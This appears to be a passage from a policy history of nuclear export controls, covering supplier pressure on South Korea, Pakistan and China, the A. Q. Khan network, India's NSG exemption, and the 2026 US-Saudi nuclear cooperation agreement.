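The French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, was less enthusiastic about the contract than the CEA. *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) describes him as caught between Washington and the followers of Charles de Gaulle in his own government, who would have attacked him for cancelling on American orders. He asked Ford to get the Koreans to cancel instead, and delayed approving the project. Meanwhile, he was asking the United States for help with ballistic missiles and for a powerful computer. In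 December 1975, the French company told a South Korean official that Giscard was holding up the project because he doubted Seoul's peaceful intentions.

That same month South Korea asked what American nuclear help it would get for cancelling. The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023) reports that Washington offered to send officials to discuss cooperation, but only after Seoul had given up the plant. South Korea cancelled in January 1976. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* reports that Kissinger agreed with the Canadian foreign minister that the allies had struck a "knockout blow". Washington and Seoul then held two rounds of talks on American help but did not revise their nuclear cooperation agreement.

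Choi and Lee think South Korea gave up once it saw that Giscard would not honour the contract. They also think progress on American military help moved Giscard to refuse, though the evidence for that is mainly timing, and some of the help was still waiting for Congress. South Korea was under pressure from two suppliers when it learned that the third was wavering, so we cannot tell from the sequence which of them mattered most. The Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, however, describes continued South Korean activity after 1975, which led the United States to threaten to break the alliance.

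### France and Pakistan

France also agreed to build a reprocessing plant at Chashma, in Pakistan. When Kissinger objected in March 1976, the French foreign minister replied that the sale was consistent with the principles of the London meetings and that he saw no reason not to sign, according to the State Department's *Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1976). His argument had some basis, because the guidelines asked only for safeguards and "restraint". France used that loose wording to defend a sale that other suppliers opposed.

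The United States pushed less hard over Pakistan than it had over South Korea. According to an American government paper in the National Security Archive, Washington's information on South Korea's covert programme and the danger of nuclear weapons on the Korean peninsula justified the greater effort there. Washington also had less leverage over Pakistan, because Pakistan did not depend on American troops. Canada cut off nuclear exports and technical aid to Pakistan, but work at Chashma went on.

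In December 1976 France announced that it would sell no more reprocessing plants. The Press' *French nuclear decision* (1976), a New Zealand newspaper report, said that the Pakistani contract would apparently go ahead, and that France would guarantee fuel for anyone who bought its power reactors so that they would not need their own reprocessing plants. A few weeks later, according to the British Foreign Office papers in *Pages 56-59 from FCO 66927* (2023), France was willing to cancel the Pakistani contract too, but Pakistan was unlikely to agree before its election in March 1977. President Giscard had let South Korea take responsibility for cancelling its contract, but Pakistan would not take responsibility for cancelling its own.

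France finally withdrew from Pakistan's reprocessing plant project in 1978. French officials refused to announce the decision because they feared controversy at home, according to a cable in the Wilson Center's *Smith-Jacomet Meeting* (1978). In November, French civil engineers were still working at the Chashma site and telling Paris what they saw, according to the Wilson Center's *Pakistan Reprocessing Plant* (1978). Pakistan blamed Washington, and its military ruler, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, described relations with the United States as at their "lowest ebb" in a document published by the Wilson Center.

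Pakistan began looking for another supplier. The Wilson Center's *Elysée Views on Reprocessing Issues* (1978) records that a member of Giscard's staff told American diplomats Pakistan was determined to finish the reprocessing plant. France later learned that Pakistan was secretly trying to buy the missing technology. Pakistan also had a second route to a weapon, an enrichment plant, and Britain had noticed it seeking parts for that plant in 1976.

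British officials expected their refusal to export inverters for that plant to damage relations further. In a 1978 file, *Page 121 from FCO 372113* (2023), they proposed telling Pakistan that Britain was introducing general controls on such inverters, so that the refusal would look less like a judgement on one customer. These measures came too late to stop the programme. The CIA warned in a monthly report, quoted by the National Security Archive, that the West's "best efforts" had not been enough and that Pakistan might obtain the main components it still lacked. Officials in Washington still believed that controls guided by intelligence could delay Pakistan and raise its costs. That aim is more realistic than prevention once a buyer has moved from ordering whole plants to ordering parts.

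### China before it joined the group

China was the most important outside supplier of the 1980s and 1990s. It did not join the NPT until 1992. In 1983 it secretly agreed to build a reactor in Algeria, which was not a party to the treaty either. American officials believe that in the early 1980s China gave Pakistan a bomb design and highly enriched uranium. In 1991 China sent Iran uranium that Iran failed to report to the IAEA.

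The Algerian reactor became public knowledge in 1991, during construction. The pressure then fell mainly on Algeria, which accepted safeguards on the reactor the following year and later joined the NPT. China kept its contract. Exposure brought the reactor under inspection, which was probably as much as anyone could achieve at that stage.

The dispute over ring magnets involved a much smaller sale. In 1994 and 1995 a Chinese state company sold about 5,000 of these parts, which are suited to centrifuges, for about $70,000 to the Pakistani laboratory that enriched uranium for weapons. After the sale came to light, the United States asked its Export-Import Bank to hold back new loans for projects in China. The loans financed American exports, so the measure also hurt American companies, which wanted it lifted. China said its government had not known of the sale. In May 1996 it promised not to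 assist nuclear facilities outside safeguards, and Washington imposed no sanctions. The promise fell short of the NSG's full-scope condition, so China could still sell Pakistan reactors that would be under inspection.

The United States could offer China reactor sales, a better inducement than a suspended loan. The two governments had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1985, but American companies could not sell reactors under it until the President certified China's conduct. In October 1997 China joined the Zangger Committee and promised to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran. It also dropped a plan to sell Iran a plant that would prepare uranium for enrichment. President Clinton made the certification in January 1998.

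China issued its export regulations in the same period, covering nuclear exports in 1997 and dual-use goods in 1998, and joined the NSG in 2004. In a 2010 statement, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the country's controls since the 1990s as stringent. It adds that China amended both regulations after joining, to make full-scope safeguards a condition of nuclear exports and to introduce the catch-all principle. So the two rules that would have restricted China most came with membership, and it relied on the grandfather clause to exempt later reactor sales to Pakistan from the safeguards condition.

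China gave up nuclear trade with Iran more completely than trade with Pakistan. Kroenig's theory would predict this, because China and Pakistan had a common rival in India, while China's sales to Iran were more commercial. But the United States also offered China a specific reward for ending trade with Iran and had nothing comparable to offer for ending trade with Pakistan. China was joining many international bodies in these years and may also have wanted the reputation for its own sake. Its public statements do not distinguish between these motives.

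### The A. Q. Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco. He returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the European companies that made the parts. He ran the enrichment programme there, and his agents became skilled at buying from countries with export controls. From the late 1980s he and his partners used many of the same contacts to sell centrifuge technology.

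Iran bought designs and parts after a 1987 meeting in Dubai, and bought more in the 1990s. North Korea received centrifuges and designs. Libya, which had little industry, ordered a complete enrichment plant starting in 1997 and also received documents describing a bomb. In 2004 Khan admitted selling secrets to all three countries, but he later retracted the admission, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

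The Libyan order shows how the trade worked. A trading company in Dubai, run by an associate of Khan's, coordinated it. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts. Workshops in Turkey and South Africa worked on electrical equipment and piping, and engineers and middlemen from Switzerland, Germany and Britain supplied expertise, materials and machines. Goods went to Dubai under false descriptions, then on to Libya with new papers.

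Most of the people in this chain did not need to know the whole plan. The Malaysian factory's owners said they thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia had no comprehensive law on strategic exports until 2010. An official who examined one shipment would have seen metal parts going from one trading port to another. Under the NSG's guidelines, suppliers should judge the end use and the end-user, but the network gave them false information about both.

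Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates were outside the group, but Germany, Switzerland, Britain and South Africa were members throughout the Libyan project, and Turkey joined in 2000. The network used non-member countries mainly for manufacturing and transshipment, and relied on member countries for much of its skill and machinery. Recruiting Malaysia and the Emirates would therefore have solved only part of the problem. The network also depended on the state programme of Pakistan, another outsider, for its designs and some of its equipment.

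Pakistan's government maintains that Khan acted on his own, but many outside observers doubt this, particularly in the case of North Korea, which was selling missiles to Pakistan at the time. If senior officers approved the transfers to North Korea, diplomatic pressure could in principle have influenced them. Otherwise, the government had to gain control of its own laboratory before it could credibly promise other countries that it would restrain exports. It removed Khan from the laboratory in 2001, partly under American pressure, but his network continued to operate in Dubai and Malaysia.

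Intelligence and interception eventually broke up the network. In October 2003 the United States and its partners had a German-owned ship, the BBC China, diverted to Italy, where officials removed thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya was already negotiating with Britain and the United States over its weapons, and in December it gave up the programme and handed over documents and equipment that exposed its suppliers. Khan confessed in February 2004. The Pakistani government pardoned him but kept him under house arrest until 2009. Courts in several countries convicted his associates but mostly gave them light or suspended sentences.

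This came before Libya's plant worked, but much too late for Iran, which had received its designs more than a decade earlier, because nobody can take back a design once an engineer has learned to use it.

### North Korea and Syria

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the eastern Syrian desert. American intelligence officials said publicly in April 2008 that it had been a reactor, built with North Korean help and close to completion. Their evidence included photographs from inside the building, which resembled North Korea's own plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon. Syria denied this, cleared the site and built over it. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared.

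No supplier group had any influence over this sale. North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, had been under American sanctions for decades, and did almost no nuclear trade that anyone could cut off. In October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, the UN Security Council ordered it to stop exporting nuclear-related goods, so continuing the sale would violate a Council order as well as a guideline. American officials believed that cooperation continued.

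Syria belonged to the NPT and had full-scope safeguards. The NSG's export conditions would have made little difference, since a buyer that hides a reactor will not ask its supplier for an assurance. North Korea's promises had little value either. In October 2007, a month after the bombing of the reactor, North Korea reaffirmed a commitment not to transfer nuclear materials, technology or know-how.

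The reactor was unusable only because Israel attacked another country. An attack is a different kind of remedy from denial notifications or loan conditions. Few governments would want to rely on it, and it works only against something large enough to find and bomb.

### Outsiders that follow the guidelines

Israel, India and Pakistan have nuclear industries and no NPT commitments, yet all three have adopted controls modelled on the NSG's. Mark Hibbs argues in *Riyadh's Uranium Enrichment Option* (2018) that all three now take the NSG's guidelines into account in their decisions.

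Israel has declared that it follows the guidelines, and in 2004 it issued an order controlling nuclear exports on the basis of the suppliers' lists. South African court records describe an earlier trade, in the 1970s, of Israeli tritium, a gas used in nuclear weapons, for South African uranium. No comparable sale since 2004 is well documented. But Israel is secretive about its nuclear work and would have obvious reasons not to arm its neighbours even without the guidelines, so the lack of documented sales is weak evidence that the guidelines influence it.

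India promised the United States in 2005 that it would adhere to the guidelines and would not transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that lacked it. It passed a new export-control law the same year. These promises were part of the bargain that led to its 2008 exemption, which was a large concession to India. India had already shown some caution in the early 1990s, when it considered selling Iran a research reactor but dropped the idea under American pressure. It has never run anything like the Khan network, so it is hard to say how much its promises changed its behavior.

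Pakistan is the most informative of the three because its past conduct was so bad. It passed an export-control law in 2004 and published its first control lists the next year. When it applied for NSG membership in 2016, it notified the group that it was implementing the guidelines. Pakistan's rules, as quoted by Hibbs, contain a "strong presumption of denial" for enrichment and reprocessing technology.

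Hibbs's article was about Saudi Arabia, which eventually wanted to enrich uranium. Observers had long named Pakistan as the most likely source of help, though Hibbs calls the reports of past dealings between the two countries unconfirmed. He argues that Pakistan had good reason to refuse, because it wanted to repair its reputation and to be included in any discussion of Indian membership. A secret sale could have ended its chances of joining and might have brought the matter before the Security Council, even though the guidelines themselves carry no penalties. Hibbs thinks that if Israel, India, Pakistan and all the members followed the rules, Saudi Arabia would have only North Korea left to ask.

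This incentive weakens if Pakistan concludes that it will never be admitted. Hibbs recognises the problem and notes that Pakistan can use the possibility of future non-compliance to bargain for admission. Partly for this reason, he wants the group to admit both India and Pakistan, though admission would remove the incentive.

Hibbs shows convincingly that Pakistan had a motive to follow the guidelines, but he cannot show that they changed any particular decision, since neither Pakistan nor Saudi Arabia has published a request and a refusal. Pakistan also had to answer to the United States after 2004, and it may not have received an offer it liked. In March 2018, a month after his article appeared, Washington put seven Pakistani companies under trade restrictions on proliferation grounds. The restrictions were a warning about Pakistan's continuing nuclear procurement, but a country can evade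 other countries' export controls while keeping to its own.

### Which levers worked on whom

The same measure often worked in one case and failed in another, depending on what the target stood to lose.

| Lever | Where it had some effect | Where it had little |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back the buyer's other nuclear purchases | South Korea, over reactor credits and the Canadian reactor | Pakistan, after Canada cut it off |
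| Offering the supplier technology or trade | China over Iran, India, perhaps France over South Korea | China over Pakistan |
| A partner's veto over shared technology | West Germany over centrifuges | West Germany over the rest of the Brazilian deal |
| Diplomatic pressure on the supplier alone | France over future reprocessing sales | West Germany over its existing contract |
| The prospect of membership | Pakistan, on Hibbs's argument | North Korea |
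| Interception or force | The Khan network's Libyan order, Syria | Designs and parts that Iran already had |

Requests worked best on suppliers that had broad and valuable relations with the government making the request. Giscard wanted American technology, and China wanted American reactors. West Germany refused Carter, even though it depended on Washington for its defence far more than France did. Carter could have threatened to use that dependence against it, but carrying out the threat would have endangered NATO, and Schmidt knew that. The Dutch got further with a veto over fuel deliveries, because they could use it without endangering anything as important.

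Governments that want to stop a sale have a much better chance before anyone signs a contract. France and West Germany both gave up future reprocessing sales while refusing to break, or even discuss breaking, contracts they had already signed. The guidelines protect existing contracts because of this reluctance.

In the deals of the 1970s, suppliers and buyers also passed the blame to each other. Giscard wanted South Korea to cancel, and South Korea wanted compensation for cancelling. France wanted Pakistan to agree, and then wanted nobody to announce what it had done. Quiet diplomacy let each government retreat without admitting that Washington had made it do so, which would have been impossible after a public demand.

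Archives can show that a French company told a Korean official about Giscard's delay weeks before Seoul cancelled, which a count of completed sales would miss. But they are a poor guide to how often pressure succeeds, because historians know most about a few large, controversial deals between governments that later opened their files. A supplier that quietly turned down an enquiry may have left no record, and smuggling networks that nobody caught are missing too. The missing refusals make restraint look less effective than it was, the missing smuggling makes it look more effective, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

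The buyers in these cases responded differently. South Korea backed down because it could not risk losing an ally. Brazil and Pakistan lost a supplier and went looking for parts, other partners and their own methods. Stopping a sale delayed the work in both countries, and the outcome depended on how other governments used the delay. Brazil eventually accepted full inspection and joined the NSG in 1996. Pakistan built the bomb and then sold enrichment technology to others.

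## Exceptions that members made for India, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia

In September 2008 the NSG's members agreed to sell reactors and fuel to India, whose 1974 nuclear test had led to the group's creation. China has built reactors in Pakistan without asking the group for an exception, and in July 2026 the United States signed an agreement that could eventually put an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia. India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons and keep part of their programmes closed to inspectors, so they cannot meet the full-scope condition. Saudi Arabia meets it but has refused the Additional Protocol, which has been part of the group's guidelines for buyers of enrichment technology since 2011.

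### India's exemption

By the early 2000s India's mines could not comfortably supply enough uranium for both its power stations and its weapons programme. Since 1992 NSG members had been allowed to sell it fuel only under one of the two exceptions in the guidelines. Russia used the safety exception to supply Tarapur, a power station with two American-built reactors. Almost all the other members told Russia that the sale was inconsistent with its commitments, but Russia delivered the fuel in 2001 and sent more in 2006.

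The United States offered India a more lasting solution in July 2005, when President George W. Bush promised Prime Minister Manmohan Singh that he would seek changes to American law and to the suppliers' rules. India's promises on exports were part of the deal. Singh also promised to separate civil plants from military ones, put the civil plants under IAEA safeguards, sign an Additional Protocol and continue a voluntary halt to nuclear testing. India agreed to work towards a treaty to end production of weapons material, but did not agree to stop its own production in the meantime.

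India chose which plants counted as civil. Of its 22 power reactors then running or under construction, it offered to open 14 to inspection by 2014. It excluded the other eight, along with its fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium well suited to weapons. In 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act, which let the President exempt India from the American requirement for full-scope safeguards. In August 2008 the IAEA's board approved a safeguards agreement for the plants India had listed.

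The NSG then needed two meetings in Vienna to reach consensus. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and a few other members wanted to rule out enrichment and reprocessing sales and to end trade automatically if India tested another weapon. The United States pressed them to drop these conditions. On 5 September India's foreign minister publicly repeated his country's commitments, including the halt to testing, and the next day the members agreed to the exemption.

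Under the exemption, members may sell listed items to India for peaceful use in safeguarded civil plants. The exemption waives the full-scope safeguards condition, but the other guidelines still apply. The members' statement lists India's commitments and allows any member to call for consultations if circumstances require them. Everyone understood that a nuclear test would be such a circumstance, but the members did not commit in advance to stopping trade.

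Critics objected that India would get most of the benefits of NPT membership without giving up its weapons. They also worried that if India could import fuel for its power stations, it could use more of its own uranium to make plutonium for bombs. Supporters replied that a government determined to build bombs would have given them priority over electricity anyway, and that a weapons programme needs much less uranium than a fleet of power reactors. Both sides' arguments about uranium are reasonable. The deal gave India no new way to make plutonium, but India no longer had to choose between using its uranium for warheads and using it for electricity.

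Supporters also pointed to the additional inspections. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, welcomed the deal because it would put more of India's programme under safeguards. Inspections usually give assurance that a state is not making weapons, but nobody doubted that India was making them in its other plants, so inspectors could confirm only that imported material stayed in the civil part of the programme. Critics also consider India's Additional Protocol a weak version of the standard text, which India had no obligation to adopt in full because it is outside the NPT, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), a research and advocacy group in Washington.

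Uranium producers and Russia gained most of the trade with India. Canada, which had ended nuclear cooperation with India after the 1974 test, signed a new agreement in 2010 and began delivering uranium in 2015. Kazakhstan and Russia also sold India fuel, and Russia contracted to build four more reactors at Kudankulam, where it was already supplying two under a 1988 agreement. The Bush administration had told Congress that American companies would sell reactors too, but none has done so since 2008, according to the Arms Control Association. One reason was a 2010 Indian law that exposed equipment suppliers to claims after an accident.

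Three years after the exemption, the members who had wanted to keep enrichment and reprocessing out of it succeeded. The 2011 criteria for such sales require the buyer to belong to the NPT, which excludes India. Indian officials complained that this took back part of the exemption, but India had no vote.

### The membership bids

India can already buy reactors and fuel, so a vote is much of what it would gain from joining the NSG. India applied in May 2016, with American support, and Pakistan applied about a week later. The members met in Seoul that June but could not agree on either application.

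China led the opposition to India's application. It argued that applicants should belong to the NPT, and that members should agree on criteria that applied equally to all states outside the treaty before admitting any of them. This linked India's application to Pakistan's. Several smaller members also wanted general criteria, though most of them were concerned about the treaty rather than Pakistan.

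India replied that compliance with the NPT is one of the factors members consider, not a fixed requirement, and that France took part in the group for years before it joined the treaty. The group's description of its admission procedure supports the first point. The example of France is less helpful to India, because the other suppliers needed France in 1975 to reach any agreement, while India exports little nuclear equipment and already says it follows the guidelines.

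Late in 2016 Rafael Grossi, who had recently chaired the Nuclear Suppliers Group and now heads the IAEA, circulated a draft list of commitments that applicants outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty might make. One was that the first to join would not block the other. Members did not adopt the draft, and ten years after applying, neither India nor Pakistan belongs to the group. Since any existing member can keep both out, India would need either China's agreement or a package that also admitted Pakistan, whose record includes the Khan network.

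### China's reactors in Pakistan

The United States refused Pakistan's request for a nuclear deal like India's, and Pakistan continued to buy reactors from China. The first reactor at Chashma began operating in 2000, and China agreed to supply a second shortly before joining the NSG in 2004. Both reactors clearly fall under the grandfather clause for earlier agreements and contracts.

The third and fourth reactors caused the dispute. When the plans became public around 2010, China said that the cooperation was peaceful, under IAEA safeguards and consistent with its international obligations. It argued that the clause covered the new reactors because they fell under an older cooperation agreement with Pakistan. American officials answered that China had not described these reactors when it joined, and therefore needed a specific exemption from the group, as India had needed one.

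China never asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group for an exemption to sell Pakistan two more reactors at Chashma. The group's members discussed the sale but did not stop it. In 2011 the IAEA's board approved safeguards for both reactors, which were running by 2017. China also built two much larger reactors near Karachi, and work on a fifth reactor at Chashma began at the end of 2024.

The clause's wording is loose enough to allow China's argument. But China's reading could let a general promise of cooperation made before 2004 cover every reactor China ever sells to Pakistan. The members presumably did not intend an open-ended exception, so the American reading fits the purpose of the clause better.

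American objections were also awkward because they came two years after the exemption for India. China could reasonably say that Washington had opened the market to its own strategic partner and now wanted to close it to China's. However, the United States had asked the group for a decision, which gave reluctant members a chance to bargain and led India to repeat its promises in public. China interpreted the rule for itself, so the group got no new commitments from Pakistan in return for the reactors.

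### The gold standard and the Saudi negotiations

American negotiators have tried to get some buyers to promise more than the NSG asks. In its 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) gave up enrichment and reprocessing. Specialists call such a promise the "gold standard", and many members of Congress use the term to include an Additional Protocol.

Only two of the 26 American nuclear cooperation agreements now in place meet the gold standard, those with the UAE and Taiwan, according to Menton's (2026) Carnegie Endowment article, *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*. Vietnam renounced enrichment only in the legally non-binding preamble to its agreement, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*. Congress did not try to block that agreement, which took effect in 2014. But the Bulletin of the Atomic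 Scientists reports that Washington insisted on a binding renunciation from Jordan and Saudi Arabia because it worried more about proliferation in the Middle East, and both sets of talks stalled.

The Additional Protocol has been a much more common condition than the gold standard. Menton says that the United States has required it of nuclear partners since George W. Bush's presidency, and that the only partners now without one are Argentina and Brazil, which have their own regional inspection arrangement. Energy Secretary Chris Wright defended the Saudi agreement by claiming that only two partners had accepted the protocol, but he seems to have confused it with the gold standard.

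Saudi Arabia has no power reactors. It plans two large ones near its border with Qatar and the UAE, and has invited bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies. Its energy minister said in 2019 that the kingdom wanted "to go for the full cycle", including enrichment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. The kingdom has had full-scope safeguards since 2009, but for most of that time a protocol meant for states with little or no nuclear material greatly reduced inspections. Saudi Arabia was slow to give up the protocol when the IAEA asked.

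Saudi leaders' statements about Iran are the main reason for concern. In 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said his country did not want a bomb but would follow "as soon as possible" if Iran developed one. The Arms Control Association finds no evidence that Saudi Arabia has broken its NPT obligations.

The United States negotiated with Saudi Arabia for more than a decade over enrichment and the Additional Protocol. As a senator, Marco Rubio wrote a bill with the Democrat Edward Markey that would have required both the protocol and a renunciation of enrichment, but it did not pass. Congress did adopt a weaker rule in a defence act for 2020, which requires a president who wants an agreement without the protocol to first send Congress a report justifying it. The Trump administration sent that report in November 2025, when Rubio was Secretary of State. Wright and his Saudi counterpart signed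 the agreement on 20 and 22 July 2026, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) presented it as the basis for a partnership worth billions of dollars.

### Inspection at covered sites

The two governments signed a bilateral safeguards agreement in place of the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA would carry it out. The IAEA's board must approve the agreement before any cooperation can start. The Arms Control Association, which reviewed the text, says the safeguards agreement applies only to "covered sites", where the two countries carry out activities under their nuclear agreement. All conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing under the nuclear agreement must take place at these sites.

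Inspectors would have considerable access to a covered site. They could arrive with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already there, and take environmental samples. Saudi Arabia would describe each building and its contents, report relevant imports from the United States, and give the IAEA a ten-year plan for its fuel-cycle work.

But a government that wanted to hide enrichment would do it somewhere else. If inspectors suspected that a workshop elsewhere in the country was making centrifuge parts, they could ask to visit it under an Additional Protocol, even if it contained no nuclear material. The bilateral agreement apparently gives them no such right. If a visit to a covered site does not settle a question, the two governments promise only to consult the IAEA at once about how to resolve it. The agency can still request a "special inspection" under ordinary full-scope safeguards,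 but this is confrontational, and North Korea refused one in 1993.

The agreement also seems to leave out uranium mining and milling that Saudi Arabia does on its own, so the IAEA might not know how much ore the kingdom has. It would not cover a reactor or fuel plant bought from another country either. Menton therefore asks whether the administration expects the Saudi programme to grow beyond cooperation with the United States. The covered sites could include almost the whole programme if American companies and their partners build everything, but very little of it if Saudi Arabia hires a South Korean or Chinese bidder to build its first reactors.

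Grossi has called the inspection terms satisfactory, according to *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI in early December 2026. His opinion matters because his inspectors would do the work. The terms go beyond what the NPT requires, but they are better suited to detecting the diversion of material from a known plant than to finding hidden facilities like Iraq's.

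### The path to enrichment

The agreement leaves enrichment open, although President Trump announced that there would be none under it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) urged Congress to read the fine print. Once the agreement is in force, the two countries will begin a two-year study of enrichment and conversion, the step that turns uranium into a gas for enrichment. After the study, uranium supplied or produced under the agreement may be enriched in Saudi Arabia if both governments agree in writing. The limit would be 5% uranium-235, enough for ordinary power reactors. The governments could raise it to 20% after a second study devoted to that level.

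The United States keeps the right to refuse at each step. Menton points out that the text neither obliges it to supply sensitive technology nor authorises the transfer of restricted data. She thinks the study may only postpone the issue, since it is hard to see how the study could find a commercial case for enrichment in a country with no reactors. Wright has said much the same: "They don't even have a nuclear reactor yet." Saudi uranium would not help the case, because an international survey described the kingdom's ore deposits as "severely uneconomic" to mine.

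If the study favoured enrichment, American companies might build and run a "black box" plant, in which Saudi staff would have no access to the centrifuges. This idea comes from press reports, and the public text has no details. The Arms Control Association doubts that the arrangement would keep the technology out of Saudi hands, because Saudi regulators would need some information about the plant to license it, and the government could seize it in a crisis. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state, even on these terms.

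The United States may not have much enrichment technology of its own to supply. The Foreign Policy Research Institute notes that the main enrichment plant in the United States belongs to Urenco and uses European centrifuges, while the American company Centrus has little commercial experience. If a "black box" plant in Saudi Arabia used Urenco centrifuges, the governments behind Urenco would presumably have to consent, and two of them vetoed the export of centrifuges to Brazil in the 1970s.

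If the study does not support enrichment, Saudi Arabia will still be free after ten years to pursue it alone or with another partner, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026). An enrichment plant built that way would probably fall outside the bilateral safeguards. The ten-year term may be in one of two side letters that the administration classified and has declined to release. If the report is accurate, the United States has obtained a delay in Saudi enrichment rather than the permanent renunciation it once asked for.

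### Whether the agreement breaks the 2011 criteria

The Arms Control Association says that the administration rejected the NSG's guidelines on the Additional Protocol. The association's later article, *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker* (2026), adds that the United States had led the long effort to tighten the rules in 2011. On this reading, opening a path to enrichment for a buyer without a protocol is already a departure from the standard the United States championed. The administration's unclassified assessment for Congress does not discuss this conflict.

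A defender of the agreement could cite the "pending this" alternative in the guidelines, under which other safeguards can temporarily substitute for a protocol. The Saudi safeguards agreement would involve the IAEA and need its board's approval, so it might qualify under the looser reading of that alternative.

This argument has two weaknesses. Saudi Arabia has refused a protocol for years, so it is hard to call one pending. And the alternative fits the joint agency of Argentina and Brazil, which covers all the nuclear material in both countries, while the Saudi agreement covers selected sites. Approval by the board would show that the IAEA can apply the agreement, but not that the NSG's members consider it an adequate substitute. The argument would be much more convincing if Saudi Arabia started negotiating a protocol during the two-year study.

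The agreement alone does not breach the wording of the criteria. They govern when suppliers may authorise a transfer, and the United States has authorised none. A future administration could still make the protocol a condition of any enrichment plant. This is less reassuring as policy, because American negotiators had their best chance to get a protocol before signing, while Saudi Arabia was still seeking the agreement.

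The dispute over the protocol has drawn attention away from the criterion on export controls. In its own assessment, the administration says that Saudi Arabia "currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations". The kingdom could pass such laws before the study ends, and would find that far easier than accepting new inspections. Until it does, a transfer would be hard to justify under the criteria, even if every member accepted the bilateral safeguards.

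Other parts of the plan fit the guidelines fairly well. The 20% ceiling matches the group's, the initial 5% limit is stricter, and a black box would serve the group's aim of keeping buyers from copying a plant. The United States would decide for itself whether this was enough, as China did over Chashma.

### Would China or Russia supply Saudi Arabia instead?

Supporters of the agreement say that Saudi Arabia will build a nuclear programme whatever Washington does. In *Experts react*, a collection of Atlantic Council comments, Jennifer Gordon argues that the only question was whether the kingdom would work with the United States and its allies or with Russia or China. She says American involvement brings cooperation on non-proliferation and influence over the programme. Rubio has made a similar case. In the text, Saudi Arabia agrees to work with "qualified suppliers", a category designed to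 favour American companies, though the two governments can agree to add others.

This argument is sound for reactors. Russian and Chinese companies have already been invited to bid, and Menton notes that other suppliers have historically not asked for the same assurances as the United States. By insisting on a strict condition, the United States might therefore lose the order without changing how Saudi Arabia behaves. But allowing enrichment is a separate matter, and the comparison with China and Russia is much weaker there.

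Neither country has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, although both already cooperate with it on nuclear matters. Menton finds that neither has shown much interest in selling such technology to its clients. Russia has a commercial reason, according to the Arms Control Association, because its state nuclear company, Rosatom, likes to sell fuel for the whole life of its reactors, and a customer that enriches its own uranium needs less of that fuel. Both countries are NSG members, so the same criteria apply to them.

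Although the Foreign Policy Research Institute opposes the agreement, it is less confident about this. It thinks Saudi Arabia, if it wants enrichment soon, is more likely to turn to Russia or China than to wait for American industry, as it turned to China for ballistic missiles. That is possible, but the missile sale is a poor guide because missiles, unlike enrichment, do not compete with a long fuel contract. Nobody outside these governments knows what China or Russia would offer if Saudi Arabia asked, and the administration has not published evidence of any offer.

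Matthew Kroenig, another of the Atlantic Council's contributors, argues in his theory of sensitive nuclear assistance that powerful states have the most reason not to provide it. He supports closer relations with Riyadh but calls it a mistake to allow enrichment there. He argues that American policy on enrichment has worked because Washington applied it to friends, including South Korea, Taiwan and the UAE, as well as to enemies.

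The South Korean example is already partly out of date. The American agreement with Seoul allows enrichment below 20% if a joint high-level commission approves, but for years Washington opposed using that option. Trump dropped the opposition in November 2025, and the two governments are now negotiating over what South Korea may do. South Korea's case for enrichment is much stronger than Saudi Arabia's because the United States will not provide the technology, and South Korea has large reactors to fuel and an Additional Protocol in force. Other buyers, however, may notice mainly that two American partners gained a path to enrichment within a year.

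### Has the Saudi agreement entered into force?

By early December 2026 the agreement had not taken effect. WPXI reported that it was due to do so after 14 December unless both houses of Congress voted to stop it. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), an analysis published on 3 December by the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, also predicted that it would take effect that month.

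The same article says the administration submitted the agreement on 24 July. This is probably an error for 24 August, the date Davenport, the Arms Control Association and the Associated Press all give. The Congressional Record noted the documents on 27 August. The 90-day review counts only days of continuous session, which would explain why it began in August but ends in mid-December.

Opponents in Congress have tried to block the Saudi deal with resolutions of disapproval. House Democrats had introduced one by 17 September (Zengerle, 2026, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*), and Senators Merkley and Markey announced a Senate version on 15 October (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, 2026, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*). At the start of December, a Senate vote was expected within days, and aides from both parties thought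 it would be close. Several Republicans had doubts. But the resolution would also have to pass the House, and Trump could veto it.

Even if the agreement survives Congress, trade may not begin quickly. Merkley says that the two governments have yet to exchange documents needed to bring it into effect. Trump has insisted that Saudi Arabia first join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The agreement contains no such condition, and Saudi Arabia has long asked for a path to a Palestinian state before it recognises Israel. Democrats will control both houses from January, and The Straits Times' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* reports that Merkley and Markey plan to seek further restrictions then, like those Congress once imposed on the agreement with China.

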